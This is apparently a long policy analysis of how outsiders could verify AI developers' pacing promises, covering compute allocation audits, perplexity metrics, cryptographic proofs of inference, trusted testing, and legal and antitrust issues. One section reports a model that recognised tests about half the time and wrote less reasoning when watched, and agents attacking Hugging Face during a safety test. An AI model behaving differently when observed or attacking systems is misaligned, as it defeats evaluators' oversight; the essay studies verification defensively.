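Suppose a developer has the equivalent of one million H100s, and the report may be wrong about 6% of its total compute. That is 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation over 90 days, they perform

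60,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is nearly twice the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same chips could reach in about seven weeks. A report with this margin of error therefore can't rule out a large secret training run, even if it is good enough for other purposes.

It would be more useful for checking a large cut in capability research. If the hypothetical company promised to reduce this work from 66% of its compute to 15%, an error of six percentage points could put the true figure at 21%, which would still be a cut of more than two thirds.

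Tighter limits require more accurate measurement. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gave the example of requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. With an error of 6 percentage points, an auditor could not tell whether a company had stayed within that 5% or used more than twice as much.

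The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The amount is easier to measure, because measuring allocation requires classifying each job as well as counting chips.

### When safety research also improves capabilities

"Safety research" describes a purpose. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably may want to make it safer, easier to sell or both, and the log entry is the same in each case. A company required to limit its capability research could call this work safety research, and an auditor would again have to judge intentions.

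Dean and Larsen propose classifying work by its effects. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. The instruction training would therefore count as capability research, regardless of the engineer's intent. This is an improvement because an auditor can test whether the new model performs better but can't test intent.

The details of the rule are less clear. In one place, the paper counts work with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capability research. Elsewhere it allows non-capability research to have "minimal" effects, and it says the exact definition matters little as long as such research can't have large effects. It also acknowledges many edge cases. An auditor would have to turn these phrases into a single standard, and the choice between "any" and "large" as the threshold could move a great deal of research from one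 category to the other.

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon counts as safety work if the company uses the results only to decide whether to release the model. If engineers also use the results to choose training data for the next model, the test has helped improve capabilities too. OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text also has two uses, because the company tracks progress with it and its researchers try to improve the score. An auditor therefore needs to know who received a test's results and how they used them. A company could make this easier by restricting the results to named staff who do not design training runs.

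Interpretability research is harder to classify, because discovering how a model works may improve later models in unexpected ways. For example, if Goodfire finds a fault in one of OpenAI's training runs, fixing it may make a model both safer and more capable. If any effect on capabilities counts, much of the most useful interpretability work would be classified as capability research, and a cap on that research would make it compete with training larger models for computing power. Counting only large effects would require the auditor to predict their size. A company could correct its earlier reports once an effect became clear, but only after the work was done.

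Customers' use of a model raises the same problem of timing. Dean and Larsen count it as capability work if the company later trains on the output, directly or after paraphrasing it. A company may serve a customer in March and not decide until October to train on the conversation. The March report would then need a correction, which is possible because the log records what feeds into training. Lifland also warns that a company could have an externally deployed model do AI research and then use the results internally, so auditors can't assume that everything a model does for customers is unrelated to capability research.

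The earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues avoided some of these judgements. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from each project in the safety category, with limited exceptions, but would not decide whether the project improved capabilities. A company would have little reason to hide valuable capability research in that category, because publication would give its rivals the results.

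Anyone can check whether research has been published, but a company has good reasons not to publish some work, such as the results of a weapons test or a flaw in its monitoring system. An auditor would still have to classify that work. Publishing capability research could also help every developer move faster, contrary to the aim of a pacing scheme. Even so, the publication rule seems more practical for most safety research, with classification by effect for work that has to stay secret.

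### What companies already publish about their pace

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on how fast their research is moving. These figures measure the results of the research or AI's role in it, while a compute allocation measures one of its inputs.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is led by its model Claude. Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders would have to repeat the ratings on the original records to find out whether the figures are accurate.

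In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too was OpenAI's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the milestone did not mean the system could work alone for days.

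OpenAI released a more revealing series of figures in November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, shows how well the company's models have predicted text since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity:

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

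METR's researchers analysed the series, which covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Improving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The later rate is less certain because it is based on less than a year of data. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research.

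OpenAI measured all these scores itself, on its internal code. But a perplexity score is much easier to verify than a compute allocation, because a checker only has to run the finished model. For a dense model with a trillion weights and a test text of 100 million tokens, this takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in under ten minutes at 40% utilisation. OpenAI would still have to give the checker access to the private code and the weights. A match would confirm the score, but it would not show that the published series included every model OpenAI had trained.

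Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they can better understand and monitor their models. This would pace development with less need to ask what each research project is for. He acknowledges serious problems, namely that companies use different test texts and training data, and that perplexity misses improvements from reasoning and other methods outside pretraining. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that comparable figures from other developers are not available. Developers would need to agree on a common test before they could set a shared limit.

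*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because greater efficiency is driving so much of the acceleration. Efficiency gains also complicate allocation reports, since a company might halve its compute for capability research and progress just as fast if each experiment became twice as useful. The two measures would work well together. If a company reported a large cut in compute for capability research but its models' perplexity kept falling at the old rate, the auditor would know to look for more efficient methods or an error in the accounts.

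METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how outsiders could scrutinize such figures. Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores and data on training compute and spending on AI agents, and METR interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because this was an outsider's analysis of the company's data, it is stronger evidence than a figure the company calculated alone but weaker than an independent measurement.

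The public got much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose that its conclusions relied on redacted material. A short allocation report would be less informative than the full study, but the public could read it every two weeks and use it to compare companies.

### Responses from companies and critics

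The closest thing to a response from OpenAI is Pachocki's proposal, which concerns what models can do and leaves companies to decide how they divide their compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made different requests in his second essay on pacing. His principles for AI legislation begin with independently audited risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These could let an auditor check how a company allocates compute, but they do not commit the company to publishing the allocation. Mowshowitz supports auditing the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify an assessment that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Allocation reports would face the same problem, especially in how companies classify research.

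Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, would rather stop companies from using new models in-house than make them reallocate compute. Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that they consider a cap on capability research about as good as a rule that delays the use of new models in AI research, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would prefer both, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a delay last longer. They say companies should adopt whichever is more feasible, which makes the cap less central than Dean and Larsen's proposal might suggest.

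Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They have little confidence in the details of their proposal. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster unless governments used it to reach a more durable agreement.

Other proposals would need a similar classification but with different categories. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Above the threshold, companies would have an incentive to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safer research. This might be easier to audit than a cap on all capability research if the list of risky activities were short and precise. Neither approach has general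 support yet. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed.

Some opponents of pacing fear that it would let Chinese developers overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The case for publishing information about research need not depend on pacing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, for example, supports disclosing data on automated AI research so that outside experts can study and predict its effects. It presents greater openness as a return to the time when OpenAI published the details of GPT-3's training and Google published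 research on how compute and data affect a model's abilities.

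## Checking which model was tested and which is in use

Suppose a developer reports that one of its clusters spent May answering customers with a model that outsiders had tested in March. An auditor could count the chip-hours without learning whether it was the same model. People often assume that giving the March testers access to the model settles three claims at once:

- The model that customers used in May is the one the testers examined.
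- The published test scores are the ones that model achieved.
- The model behaves with customers as it behaved in the tests.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The developer may sell a later checkpoint than the one it tested, or run a test 20 times and publish only the best score. Even if it does neither, it can be wrong about how the model will behave after testing.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

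The text of a reply is poor evidence of which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design by an independent researcher, lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing: using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, allowing less reasoning or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A developer might also want testers to see a more cautious model than the one it sells, and an intruder on the server could alter replies without the developer's knowledge.

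A published hash of the weights helps a tester who receives the file, but a customer receives only text, and the hash doesn't show which file produced it. Repeating the computation would settle the matter if the customer had the weights. A proof of inference avoids the need for them:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It works like a hash, but also lets others check calculations on the hidden file.
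2. The model answers a request.
3. The developer's software generates a proof that the fingerprinted weights turn this request into this reply.
4. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request, the reply and the proof can check it on an ordinary processor.

Checking can take far less work than running the model. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of n numbers, r, and test whether

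A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 3n² steps, or roughly 3,000 times fewer when n is 10,000. If C contains an error, the check will miss it for very few choices of r. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock. With a prime of about 2³¹, the check would miss an error at most about once in two billion tries.

Practical systems must also cover steps other than multiplication. A commercial developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the weights from the checker. *Sable* (2026) describes a system without this protection. Its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits auditors of open-weight models.

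### FlashProve and its cost

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof system called FlashProve. Anthropic staff built it with researchers from several other institutions, including EPFL and MIT. They suggest that such proofs could help protect customers and check compliance with pacing requirements.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are used to process each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The developer spends about 39 minutes preparing the fingerprint, which covers roughly 16 million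 requests.

FlashProve generates proofs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so it would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens from the same model.

Proofs are still expensive compared with ordinary use. Anthropic measured 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical for most services, but proving one request in 1,000 would add only

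70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% to 95 ÷ 1,000 = 9.5%

to that baseline. As Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, explains, the baseline covers only the processing of prompts. Services also spend GPU time writing replies, so the increase in their total bill would be smaller.

Suppose a service answers a million such requests a day and proves 1,000 of the replies, drawn at random. One H100 could generate the proofs in about 2.6 hours, and they would take up 19 gigabytes. As with training segments, the service would have to commit to its replies before the draw. If it used a different model for one request in 1,000, there would be a 63% chance that a day's draw included at least one substituted reply, and a more than 99.9% chance over a week.

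Testers need more proofs than that. If a service proves one in 1,000 replies, a tester who sends 500 requests has only a 39% chance of receiving any proof. The developer should prove all 500 of the tester's replies, which would take one H100 about 78 minutes. It should also prove a random sample of customers' replies against the same fingerprint.

### When an honest reply has no proof

A developer may be unable to use FlashProve to prove a reply it generated in the usual way. The test on A, B and C requires both sides to be exactly equal, but commercial services use floating-point numbers, and rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when nobody has cheated. FlashProve therefore proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token.

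The difference is large enough to matter. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's choices at every token. The two versions may still be very similar. If they had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, a 500-token reply would match throughout only about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

The developer could serve the whole-number version to everyone, and outsiders should then test that version. FlashProve can also accept tokens other than the model's first choice, but the proof then gives weaker assurance.

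Song would check the ordinary computation instead. The service records its intermediate results, and the prover checks a random sample of steps, allowing for the rounding error in each. Each check starts from the step's recorded inputs, so errors don't build up. In calibration tests on five models, all of the roughly 3.8 million pieces of honest computation passed.

However, the guarantee is looser. By default, the system reliably catches a reply only if at least half of the computational work or half of the tokens are wrong. If half of the steps are false, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a one in two trillion chance of succeeding. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth requires 691 checks, and proofs then need about 6.6 times the resources.

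A threshold of one half is good enough for a customer worried that a cheaper model has been substituted, because replacing the model makes nearly all of the computation wrong. It is much less suitable for safety, since changing a few words can turn a refusal into dangerous advice. Song's prototype is also far from frontier scale. One proof for a model with 600 million weights took seven and a half minutes of GPU time.

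FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Outsiders can learn the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code all match. Attestable, a rival company, claims a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, but it hasn't released its code, Infobae reports.

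The weights are also only part of what customers use. Developers add hidden instructions to requests and run separate software that blocks dangerous replies. Song's fingerprint covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, but the developer would have to commit to any outside filter separately. Otherwise, a tester could confirm that customers were getting the tested weights without noticing that the developer had switched off a filter.

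### Showing that test results are genuine

A tester who runs a test knows the score first-hand, but readers may have to trust the tester, the developer or both. Proof of which model produced each reply would not show that the developer had reported every attempt.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the tester doesn't want to show the questions to the developer, who could train a later model on them. They could run the test on a computer that both trust and neither can secretly control. First, the developer commits to the weights, and the tester commits to the questions, the scoring program, the settings and the number of runs. Both sides then load their files. The computer checks the files against the commitments, runs the test, signs a statement giving the model's fingerprint, the test's hash and the score,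 and then erases the files.

Amodo, which builds verification equipment, supports this general approach and calls it "structured transparency". The two sides agree on a narrow set of claims to check, while the model's weights, customers' data and test questions stay private.

Fixing the number of runs matters because models don't always give the same answers. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of a reassuring score on any one run, a developer that can try 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one. The signed statement should therefore cover every run, including any that crashed.

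Confidential computing on existing chips could provide the trusted environment. Song objects that this moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer, whose secret keys and software have to be secure. It also limits the test to particular GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Rivals would probably want a neutral cluster instead, which they would first have to build.

The developer could also run the test on its own machines and attach a proof of inference to each answer. With FlashProve, 1,000 short questions would take less than three hours on one H100. But the developer would see the questions, and 1,024 tokens is far too few for a task in which a model works for hours with outside tools.

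Tests of dangerous abilities pose a further difficulty because they often need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If the developer has retrained that version, its weights and fingerprint differ from those of the model on sale. The developer would then have to show how it made one from the other, for example by letting a checker re-run the training between them. That should be much easier than re-running all of a frontier model's training, because the retraining is usually short.

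### Behaviour outside the test

A company can word its promises so that nobody has to establish what its leaders intend, but doubt remains about how the model will behave. Something in its weights might lead it to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and the developer may not know. Even a completely honest company couldn't remove this doubt by opening its records.

Tests cover only a tiny part of what a model will encounter. As with sampled transcripts, a clean result doesn't rule out many failures. After 10,000 safe replies in random tests, a service with 100 million requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures daily. That figure assumes that the tests resemble real use, but customers ask questions and connect tools that testers didn't anticipate. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators lack computing power and time, and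 that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

More tests would help only if the model behaved the same way whether or not it recognised them. A model that recognised every test, and behaved well whenever it did, would pass them all whether it was safe or dangerous, so its results would not help readers judge which it was.

Current models recognise tests often enough for this to be a practical problem. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* gives a second-hand account of safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which recognised around half the time that it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

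Recognising a test isn't in itself a sign of bad behaviour, since a safe model might do it too. The tests that a model fails to recognise may be the ones that matter least, which would limit what a tester could learn from the half that Astra didn't recognise. A staged chance to steal a company's secrets probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

Failing a test is much stronger evidence than passing one. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, the attack was enough to show, without statistics, that they were capable of it.

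Testers with the weights could also look inside the model for signs of hidden aims. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls current techniques obviously unreliable for this, though it is less certain about future research. Evidence from ordinary use seems more promising for now, because the model is less likely to treat it as a test. Proofs of inference would strengthen that evidence. If a customer reported a dangerous reply with a valid proof, the developer could not blame another model or accuse the customer of inventing the reply.

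### Should checkers verify only inference?

If outsiders could confirm which model a cluster was running, governments might be able to pause training without switching off the chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls this approach inference-only verification. A checker confirms that monitored chips only run permitted models, and also looks for undeclared computing. Training verification would instead check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP.

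A third proposal, in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, relies mainly on American and Chinese inspectors placed inside frontier developers. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing use.

| Approach | What it lets developers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-only verification | Run permitted models | Whether those models are safe; research carried out with their help |
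| Training verification | Run models and train within agreed limits | Whether the limits match the danger; progress from better methods |
| Inspectors inside companies | Whatever the governments agree to allow | Work that staff hide from the inspectors |

Inference is easier to check than training, which changes a model's weights at every update. A finished model's weights stay the same, so the checker can compare them with a short list of approved fingerprints. Lui reports that *AI 2040*, a plan for managing advanced AI, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

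Supporters also argue that it would be available sooner. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres, which the tools would later allow to restart.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues for fairly crude measures. One is to erase the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer could finish copying a newly trained checkpoint to the machines that serve the model. Another is to recompute enough of a cluster's outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data, so that a developer couldn't secretly send out the attempts at tasks that reinforcement learning needs. The essay estimates that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current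 algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments could use that time to build better verification. The essay acknowledges that these estimates are guesses, and a developer with much to gain might find a way sooner.

Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she doesn't dismiss it or call for a rushed move to training verification. Her caution is reasonable. A strict ban on training would also stop a developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. Approved models could add to the software overhang by helping researchers find better training methods. And the list of approved models would be only as good as the tests behind it, some of which the models may have recognised as tests.

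Hidden chips are a problem for both approaches. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that would run in a protected part of an AI chip and report only whether the chip was running a specified model or training one. The software could not detect training in an undeclared data centre. Lifland points out that a company forbidden to use its own new models in-house could get the same help from another company's released model.

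AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for tools that could withstand a hostile government, because human inspectors could do the checking if politicians wanted them to. Inspections could start sooner than either technical approach, but inspectors would see far more of a company's work than a proof of inference reveals. Amodo favours developing several verification schemes at once and asks governments and companies which claims they most need to check. Amodo has a commercial interest in the answer, but developing several schemes makes sense while none of the technical methods has been proven at scale.

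A voluntary scheme that lets companies keep training models could still use checks on inference. Suppose a developer says it used 90 million chip-hours to answer customers last quarter. Proofs for a random sample of replies could confirm which model produced them, and the auditor could then estimate how much computing all the replies required. If the estimate was 60 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the other 30 million.

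## Secrecy, competition law and the response to a breach

Even an honest developer can have good reasons to refuse an effective check. A developer that cannot account for 30 million chip-hours may be hiding a training run, or it may have used them to test a new model design that it wants to keep secret.

### Assurance and secrecy

The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem in early 1963, when negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, given that inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides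 had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

The essay applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of compute. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what the training job looks like. The answers would also show how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. Limiting what the inspector can see protects these secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Political opponents at home can use that doubt to demand further inspections, which would expose more secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use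 much the same trade-off to explain why arms control is rare.

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and are fairly easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A fermenter may also be in a factory full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres fall in between because they are hard to hide but do many kinds of work.

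Developers worry about rivals in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued over a state law on disclosing training data, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share some kinds of information with them. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that these include model architectures, the internal designs of models, because Anthropic thinks they are especially likely to leak. This concern is understandable, because a rival could learn a clever design from a short conversation, while stealing a large model's weights requires copying terabytes of data.

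Honest developers may refuse a check to protect their secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. It is stronger evidence when the check would expose fewer secrets, because honest developers then have less reason to refuse.

### How much a yes or no reveals

Supporters of verification reply that a checker doesn't need to see the secrets. A cryptographic proof can show that a developer's training compute stayed below a limit without revealing the amount, and a trusted auditor can look at everything and report only "yes" or "no". This is a good reply when there is only a single claim to check.

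A developer that has to answer the same question repeatedly can reveal more than any single answer does. Suppose it proves every two weeks that it has no large training run under way, stops sending proofs in early March, and resumes in April. Rivals now know roughly when a run began and how long it lasted. If they also know how many chips the developer has, they can estimate the run's size. War on the Rocks warns that a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring. Developers also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from old reports.

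Publishing the reports less often and after a delay would help. If quarterly reports came out three months after each quarter ended, the public would learn at the end of June about a run that finished at the end of January. That is soon enough to judge whether the developer kept its promise but far too late to serve as a warning. An auditor could receive reports in confidence without the delay.

The auditor would then hold the secrets. The essay in War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The essay concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state. It should be easier with an auditor, because the auditor has signed a contract with the developer and would lose its business if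 it leaked. But the answer about compliance may also be the information the developer most wants to protect. For example, no proof can hide the start of a large training run from the people entitled to be told about it.

### When rivals exchange plans

American competition law gives developers another reason to be careful about who receives their notices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

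An agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output. The law firm Holland & Knight doubts that a safety argument would make it lawful if a court decided its only purpose was to restrict production. In a 1978 case the firm cites, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

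In another 1978 case, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors, even about prices, do not always harm competition and are not illegal per se. But an exchange can make it easier for rivals to coordinate, and a plaintiff can use it as evidence of a secret agreement. Future plans are riskier to share than past results, and one company's figures are riskier to share than an industry-wide total.

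Dates and planned compute are therefore among the riskiest information for developers to exchange. If a company learns that its main rival won't start training until May, it might decide that it can wait too. If both then delay, a court might infer that they agreed to delay, even if neither company ever said so.

Confidentially notifying a neutral body, such as a government office or auditor, avoids most of this problem because rivals learn nothing they could coordinate on. The protection disappears if the recipient passes each company's plans to the others, since courts can treat a go-between as part of a conspiracy. The table applies these principles to developers' disclosures, though a court could reach a different result on the facts of a particular case.

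| What a developer does | Likely risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Publishes its safety tests | Low |
| Tells an auditor in confidence when its next run will start | Low, if no rival learns the date |
| Contributes to an industry total of past training compute | Fairly low, if nobody can work out one company's share |
| Tells a rival the date and size of its next run | Substantial, because it reveals future plans |
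| Agrees with a rival that both will postpone their runs | High; possibly illegal per se |

Hiding one company's share of a total is difficult when so few contribute to it. US antitrust guidance for health care used to offer some protection to surveys run by a third party if the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in 2023, but its conditions are still sensible. A survey of six frontier developers might fail the last condition, because the largest could easily own more than a quarter of their combined compute.

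A notification scheme should leave every developer free to start a run whenever it likes, so that exchanging information does not become an agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that promise to slow down collectively from companies that jointly pay for safety research but set their own timetables. A developer can also pause on its own, but it should avoid announcing that it will wait if its rivals do, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some such offers as invitations to collude.

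Embedded evaluators raise fewer competition-law problems, because each company can admit them without consulting its competitors. According to the National Law Review, the companies that signed the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Those meetings need more care. The president's support doesn't protect the companies, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval by officials gave oil companies no immunity.

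The National Cooperative Research and Production Act provides a partial safe harbour. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the authorities faces actual rather than triple damages. The Act would suit a shared project on verification tools much better than an agreement to delay products. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, although a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. For coordinated pacing, Holland & Knight stresses government involvement and possibly a new safe harbour from Congress. Dario Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law.

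### What gives a promise legal force

The law can punish a developer for lying about whether it has kept a promise, even a voluntary one. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Promises to take specific actions help courts as well as auditors, because specific claims are easier to prove false than vague ones.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework of their own design and follow it. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

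This gives developers an incentive to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, compares two of OpenAI's safety documents. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, commits OpenAI to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and to work with outside testers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It omits the commitment to stop development, mostly covers models released outside the company, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI still has the stronger document, but the penalties under SB 53 apply to the weaker one. A checker therefore needs to know which document a company is reporting on.

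Agreements with specific parties can also make promises enforceable. OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before they allowed it to restructure. Its directors must consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The chair testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice. Not For Private Gain complains that the public still doesn't know when or why. A large customer could make an annual audit a condition of its contract, which would give it the right to sue or leave.

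Companies that sell shares to the public must file detailed statements, and investors can sue over important falsehoods in them. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. These filings can also reveal facts that no transparency commitment covers. ArcaMax reports that the chipmaker Cerebras's filing to go public showed that several current and former OpenAI leaders held stakes in it. A watchdog group then accused them of self-dealing. But securities law protects investors, so a company would have to disclose a secret training run only if the run mattered to its finances.

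Reputational damage works faster than any of these, because customers and staff can leave without waiting for a court ruling. But it depends on someone finding out about the breach, and that person will often be an employee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who tells METR something in confidence may have less protection than one who goes to the government.

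In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some used disappearing messages on Signal. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to the press.

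Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

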